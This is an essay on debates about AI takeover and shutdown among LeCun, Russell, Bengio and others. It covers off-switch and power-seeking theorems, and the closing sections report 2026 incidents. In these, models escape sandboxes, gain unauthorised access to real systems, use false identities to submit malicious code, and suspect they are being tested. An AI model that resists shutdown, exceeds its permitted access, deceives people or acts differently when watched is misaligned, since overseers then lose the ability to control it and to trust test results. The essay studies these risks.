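LeCun's last resort was a second machine designed solely to neutralise the first. He claimed it would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador likewise imagined "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell found this terrifying and joked that the National Rifle Association would approve. LeCun said the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

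Specialised programs do beat general ones at chess, but there the opponent can only make chess moves. A superintelligent machine could attack in many different ways, and a defender able to anticipate them all would no longer be very specialised. As Bengio noted, the defender might also have misaligned values of its own.

Several imperfect safeguards can work well together. If each of the five failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together only one time in 100,000. But a machine that can get around one safeguard is more likely to get around the next, so the real chance of all five failing would probably be much higher.

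Bengio thought the two sides disagreed about whether people can handle value misalignment. He considered it reasonable to expect that they can, but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's own, but it shows how people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much to worry. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of everyone dying amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

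Zador agreed with much of this, including that alignment was important and unsolved, but he thought killer robots distracted from more serious issues. Bengio worried that even if good safeguards exist, one person might release a dangerous AI without them, out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. LeCun's brakes don't address this. He kept asking why we would be so stupid, but his argument holds only if every builder of a powerful machine is careful.

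### A robot that isn't sure what you want

Three years before the debate, Russell and colleagues including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan studied the off switch mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They examined the claim that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. They attributed the claim to a 2015 article about "Facebook's artificial intelligence expert," presumably LeCun.

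In the game, a robot aims to do what is good for a human, but it isn't sure whether its plan is good for her. It has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can tell her the plan and wait, so that she can either let it proceed or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits, and she knows what is good for her, she will stop the plan when it is bad, so the average rises to 0.8. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone because her decision gives it information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan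 might be either good or bad.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is sure that the plan is worth 1, and the human will stop it by mistake 1% of the time, waiting scores 0.99 and acting scores 1.00, as with the coffee. Even an uncertain robot needs a reasonably competent human. In the 80–20 example, it does better to bypass her if she makes the wrong choice more than a third of the time. Sometimes you would want the robot to do that. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

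*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance: a robot that is too certain, and knows the human to be irrational, has less incentive to allow shutdown, while one that is too uncertain defers so much that it is hardly useful. The original model also covers only a single decision, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the human's wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

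The theorem supports Russell's claim that a machine certain of its objective can have a reason to resist shutdown, and LeCun's claim that good design can remove that reason. But this design depends on the machine being unsure of its objective, whereas LeCun proposed adding terms to an objective that the machine takes as given.

### How many goals favour staying on?

A sceptic could reasonably ask whether Russell's coffee example was a convenient choice, since it covers only one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to work out how common the problem is across all possible goals. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines as human.

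For example, an agent might end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and stay there forever. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. The proof relies on swapping rewards. If a set of rewards makes shutdown best, exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for room A makes staying on best. With a thousand places to end up besides the off state, shutdown would come first in only one of every 1,001 orders.

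Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state averages 1/2 per step, while one that can choose between two permanent states averages 2/3. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single game-over state, while surviving keeps thousands of outcomes open. Under most reward functions, the agent therefore does better by staying alive, even if the rewards look nothing like the game's usual score and the agent has no human-like instinct.

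The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent acts perfectly, sees the complete state of its world and chooses among a finite number of states. The general result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

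A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality. For example, a rule with a setting from 1 to 6 might pick A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. The rule isn't designed to maximise anything, yet five of its six settings lead to B. If B offers more options than A, most settings preserve options. The argument requires only that changing the setting can change the choice, so it doesn't apply to a rule that always picks A.

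Turner has since said that the first paper wrongly treats reward as the goal of a trained system, when reward shapes the behaviour that training produces. LeCun made a related point in 2019, when he said that trained systems run without regard to their objective.

Looking back, Turner called the Facebook debate "really, really confused." He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But in his view, nobody had realised that they should be arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that the machine will learn to do it. Both probabilities depend on the particular environment and on one's beliefs about the machine's objective.

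The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorem can settle this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he writes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more bad orderings without making him much more likely to have one of them. Similarly, training doesn't pick a machine's values at random.

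Thorstad also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's method of counting, most reward functions would favour entering it. Either Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as nearly the same, in which case counting states is also a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

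Thorstad's broader complaint is that people move too quickly from "power would help" to "the agent will seize it." Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a more careful version of LeCun's case for safeguard terms. It works if engineers can give a machine concerns as broad and dependable as Thorstad's, but Russell doubted that they could.

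*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position. It finds that power, on several definitions, is useful for a wide range of goals, though to different degrees, but that this may not reveal much about how future agents will behave. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looks for this kind of reasoning in a trained language model, likewise treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis. On that view, the safety concern remains despite the philosophical objections, but they change what its defenders need to show with evidence from real systems.

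## The same arguments in later disputes, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and in June 2023 the argument over takeover moved from Facebook to a stage in Toronto. By then Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, had become much more worried. LeCun was as confident as before, but some of his reasons had changed.

### A vote in Toronto

The Munk Debates are public debates in which the audience votes on a motion before and after hearing both sides. The motion on 22 June 2023 was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

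The Hub, a Canadian news site, published interviews with all four, recorded before the debate. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem," like making turbojets safe. He said nobody had yet invented the architecture for human-level AI, so demanding that it be safe was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people and run them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where they could always turn the program off. If they couldn't make the technology safe, he said, they wouldn't build it, just as nobody built the nuclear-powered cars considered in the 1950s.

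Mitchell didn't expect a dangerous machine in the near future. She said existing systems had no desires or agency of their own, and that people project both onto anything that talks. One widely reported story was that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to him. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had suggested hiring the worker and had typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't access the web.

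Bengio mainly argued that once machines smarter than people are widely available, somebody will almost certainly give them disastrous instructions, on purpose or by mistake. He also repeated the argument from 2019 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. He didn't know whether such machines were three years away or 30, but he wanted to start preparing either way because people had acted so slowly on climate change.

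Tegmark also worried about rogue machines and malicious users, but he thought people neglected a more obvious danger. Companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI may outcompete those that don't, until humans are neither in control nor economically useful. LeCun's guardrails don't address this, because it could happen even if every machine obeyed its owner.

LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side for different reasons. Mitchell thought the dangerous machine wasn't coming, while LeCun thought it was coming and that engineers would make it safe. His view doesn't quite deny the motion, because if safety takes a lot of hard engineering, there must be a threat. Much of his disagreement with Bengio was still about whether people would succeed in making the machine safe.

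Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three points against the motion, which implies a final vote of 64% to 36% and made LeCun and Mitchell the winners. The video of the debate shows 61% to 39%. Either shift could reflect who answered the email, and a clear majority still thought AI was an existential threat. Munk Debates (2023) also said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but many more people could have switched in both directions and still produced a net swing of three points.

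### Back on Fridman's podcast

LeCun returned to Fridman's podcast in March 2024 for episode 416 and repeated several of his arguments from 2019 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said human-level AI would arrive gradually rather than as a single event. Systems as smart as a cat or a parrot would come first, and engineers would learn to build guardrails as they made them smarter. He thought this would take "at least a decade and probably much more," because there were problems researchers hadn't yet encountered.

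LeCun also reused the orangutan example, with a slightly different explanation. In 2019, he and Zador had linked the urge to dominate to testosterone. He later linked it to social life, saying that baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have the urge because they live in groups, and orangutans lack it because they don't. The objection that an AI could seek power as a means to other goals applies to both versions.

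In 2019, LeCun had described building a second machine to defeat a rogue one as a last resort. By 2024, he expected such defenses to be part of everyday life. He predicted "my smart AI police against your rogue AI," and said everybody would have an AI assistant that screened what reached them. If Vladimir Putin built a system to manipulate American voters, he argued, it would end up talking to their assistants, which would be at least as smart and would treat it like spam.

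Fridman objected that with nuclear weapons it mattered a lot who got them first. LeCun replied that AI advances spread too quickly for anyone to get far ahead. Other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, within three months. Such quick spread would help defenders keep up, but it would also help attackers. A spam filter is still good if it misses one message in a thousand, but missing one rogue AI could be a catastrophe.

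LeCun's view of how hard the work would be had changed more. In 2019, he said that a few simple terms in the objective would prevent Russell's coffee robot from harming anyone. He still expected success, but in 2023 he told The Hub that making machines helpful would be "a difficult, arduous engineering project," and in 2024 he told Fridman that there would be no silver bullet and no mathematical proof of safety.

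He also named some guardrails, including one to obey humans and another not to obey them if doing so would hurt other humans, "within limits." Fridman said he had heard that somewhere before, and LeCun agreed that it was "maybe in a book." These guardrails are close to Asimov's laws of robotics, which LeCun had called impractical in 2019. He left out the law that tells a robot to preserve itself, which is consistent with his argument that machines won't have a survival instinct. But "within limits" doesn't resolve most of what makes Asimov's laws hard to apply. Somebody still has to decide how much harm to one person justifies disobeying another, and how the machine should recognise that harm.

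### The machines he called unsafe

In his 2024 interview with Fridman, LeCun also said "they're right" about critics who worried that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, were not controllable.

His reason is the way they produce text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training can make a dangerous answer less likely, but the model never checks its whole answer against a rule before giving it. If training leaves a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer to each request, a million requests will produce about 100 dangerous answers.

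LeCun's alternative was objective-driven AI, his name for systems that choose each answer or action by optimising an explicit objective that includes guardrails. This is the same as the 2022 design, and its guardrails can still exclude only the harms they can detect.

This distinction narrows LeCun's reassurance. Before the Munk Debate, he told The Hub that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if companies scaled them up to human level, which he didn't think would work. He bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. He said he wasn't worried because he had a solution, but he also said, "we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." He was confident about a design that was still mostly a proposal, while companies were rapidly improving the kind of system he considered unsafe. Three and a half years later, language models still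 dominate the field.

He also told Fridman that by far the biggest danger was a few companies controlling what people read, which he said would happen if people got most of their information through AI assistants that those companies owned. LeCun's remedy was open-source AI, which lets people with different languages, values and politics build their own assistants. His employer, Meta, was giving away its Llama models at the time. He thought people who wanted to restrict access to AI for security reasons were making that danger more likely.

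LeCun wanted open systems to come with a minimum set of guardrails, to which each community could add its own. But anyone who can edit an objective to add a guardrail can usually delete one too. Bengio had worried in 2019 about one person releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, and open source makes that easier. LeCun answered that bad people would not have better technology than good people, which may be true but makes the case for openness depend on the AI police.

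### Leaky sandboxes

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He founded AMI Labs to build world models. The company reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun now has a large commercial stake in the view that language models are a dead end, although he held that view long before founding the company.

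He has also become more worried that the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and says some high school students are depressed because they believe them.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company reviewed its own tests in response and found three cases in which one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

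In a 1 October interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the incidents didn't worry him either and were "totally preventable." "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed."

This is close to LeCun's 2019 diagnosis of HAL as a machine that had an objective but was missing a constraint. If the agents did exactly what people asked, their instructions did not rule out breaking into another company. LeCun called that value misalignment in 2019 but described it as a faulty container in 2026.

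The two diagnoses call for different fixes. A sandbox only works until the agent finds a way out, and better agents find more ways out, while a constraint in the objective would still apply outside the sandbox. In 2023, LeCun had argued that sandboxes were a reason not to worry, because engineers could test a machine in one and turn it off. He is probably right that better-designed sandboxes would have prevented these incidents, but it's harder to promise that better design will prevent escapes through flaws nobody has discovered yet.

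LeCun's explanation also weakens one of his older arguments. In 2019, he kept asking why people would be so stupid as to build a powerful machine without safeguards. But he later told Forlini that many AI labs lacked a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint that week. If the leading companies are this careless, that is a reason to expect accidents.

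Another incident fits his explanation less well. During a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used false identities to submit malicious code to a real software project. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered this severe overreach (going beyond what was asked) and dishonesty. The model was arguably pursuing its assigned goal by a route nobody had forbidden, which is an old description of misalignment. A better sandbox would only have limited the damage.

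None of these incidents came close to a takeover, but they show that agents can cause harm while pursuing an assigned task, even with no urge to dominate. LeCun's example of orangutans does not address this part of Russell's argument.

### Bengio's present position

Bengio still thinks the danger is serious, but he has become more hopeful about a technical fix. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and told Fortune (2026) in January that its board was meant to help keep its mission grounded in democratic values and human rights. He said many leaders of AI companies shared his concerns but believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good. He called this "motivated cognition," in which people suppress thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had done the same in his own research.

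LeCun also offers a psychological explanation, but a very different one. He told Forlini that effective altruists in the AI labs suffered from "paranoia" that led them to make bad decisions, and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded." Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members work on AI risk. Amodei denies belonging to it. Both explanations might account for why people in the labs believe what they do, but they aren't evidence about whether a capable machine would resist being switched off.

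Bengio still holds the opposite view from LeCun, who says a survival drive has to be hardwired. Bengio expects it to arise as an instrumental goal, and Fortune reports his warning that companies racing to build more powerful AI could create machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

### Is it still too early?

LeCun's claim that it was too early to discuss the objectives of autonomous machines depended on nobody having a design for one, but he published a design himself in 2022. In 2023, he told The Hub that it was hard to get the best systems to run for an hour without crashing. In 2024, he told Fridman that language models "certainly can't plan." AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

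He maintains that such systems lack a world model and so don't understand the physical world. He often supports this with a calculation he gave to Fridman in 2024. A large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of words, at roughly two bytes each, for a total of 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries around 20 million bytes per second. The child has therefore taken in about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much as the model's text. Dina reports that he made the same comparison in Paris in July 2026.

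Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more useful information than a byte of vision. LeCun's own research partly supports this. His world models are supposed to ignore unpredictable details like the texture of a carpet, but the 10^15 bytes of a child's visual input include those details. The comparison suggests that children have a rich source of knowledge that text lacks, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge a machine needs in order to be dangerous.

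An agent working on a computer may need little grounding in the physical world. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that the reality in which intelligence is grounded "doesn't need to be physical," and that an agent's world might be the internet, where its actions are searches, calculations and database queries. He listed planning in such a world as an unsolved research problem. Since then, agents have become good at long tasks in this setting, however they work internally.

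LeCun has made some allowance for this. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he dismissed AI taking over the world as science fiction and said current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he also said that today's AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. But software is a large exception when the worry is agents escaping sandboxes, so "too early" no longer works as an answer about software agents, though it may still be a fair one about household robots.

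### Correction by iteration

LeCun now relies most on the argument that engineers will make AI safe by correcting it as they go. He told Fridman that nobody had discovered a general principle of turbojet safety. Engineers had spent decades refining the design, and manufacturers had no separate safety group because a better turbojet is also a safer one. He thought AI likewise needed no special safety provisions, just better AI. He expected that guardrails would sometimes be wrong and that engineers would fix them. He called the idea that a slight mistake would kill everyone "ridiculous."

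Turbojets also became safe because regulators outside the companies had to approve them. Tegmark made a similar point about medicine before the Munk Debate. He said drug companies had also asked people to trust them, until scandals led governments to require proof of safety before a drug could be sold. In Seoul, LeCun partly accepted this view when he said that AI development would be safer than building jets if people set appropriate safety standards. He also said that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is a more favorable view of the models than "intrinsically unsafe."

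Anthropic's latest figures are the best evidence for LeCun's optimism. The company tested whether its models, placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox, would use credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in only 3.1%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newer model is also better at finding software vulnerabilities. It became more capable and better behaved at the same time, as one would expect from LeCun's turbojet comparison.

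However, Mythos 5.2's responses more often included a suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in half of the scenarios, an overall rate of 3.1% means that it breaks the rules in 6.2% of the others. If it suspects one in 90% of them, that figure is 31%, not far below the old model's 39%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, and the true improvement may be close to the measured one.

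Engineers could improve turbojets by trial and error because an engine runs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. With AI, they can correct only the faults that appear in tests or that cause harm after release. To know how much of the drop from 39% to 3.1% will hold outside the laboratory, they need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.
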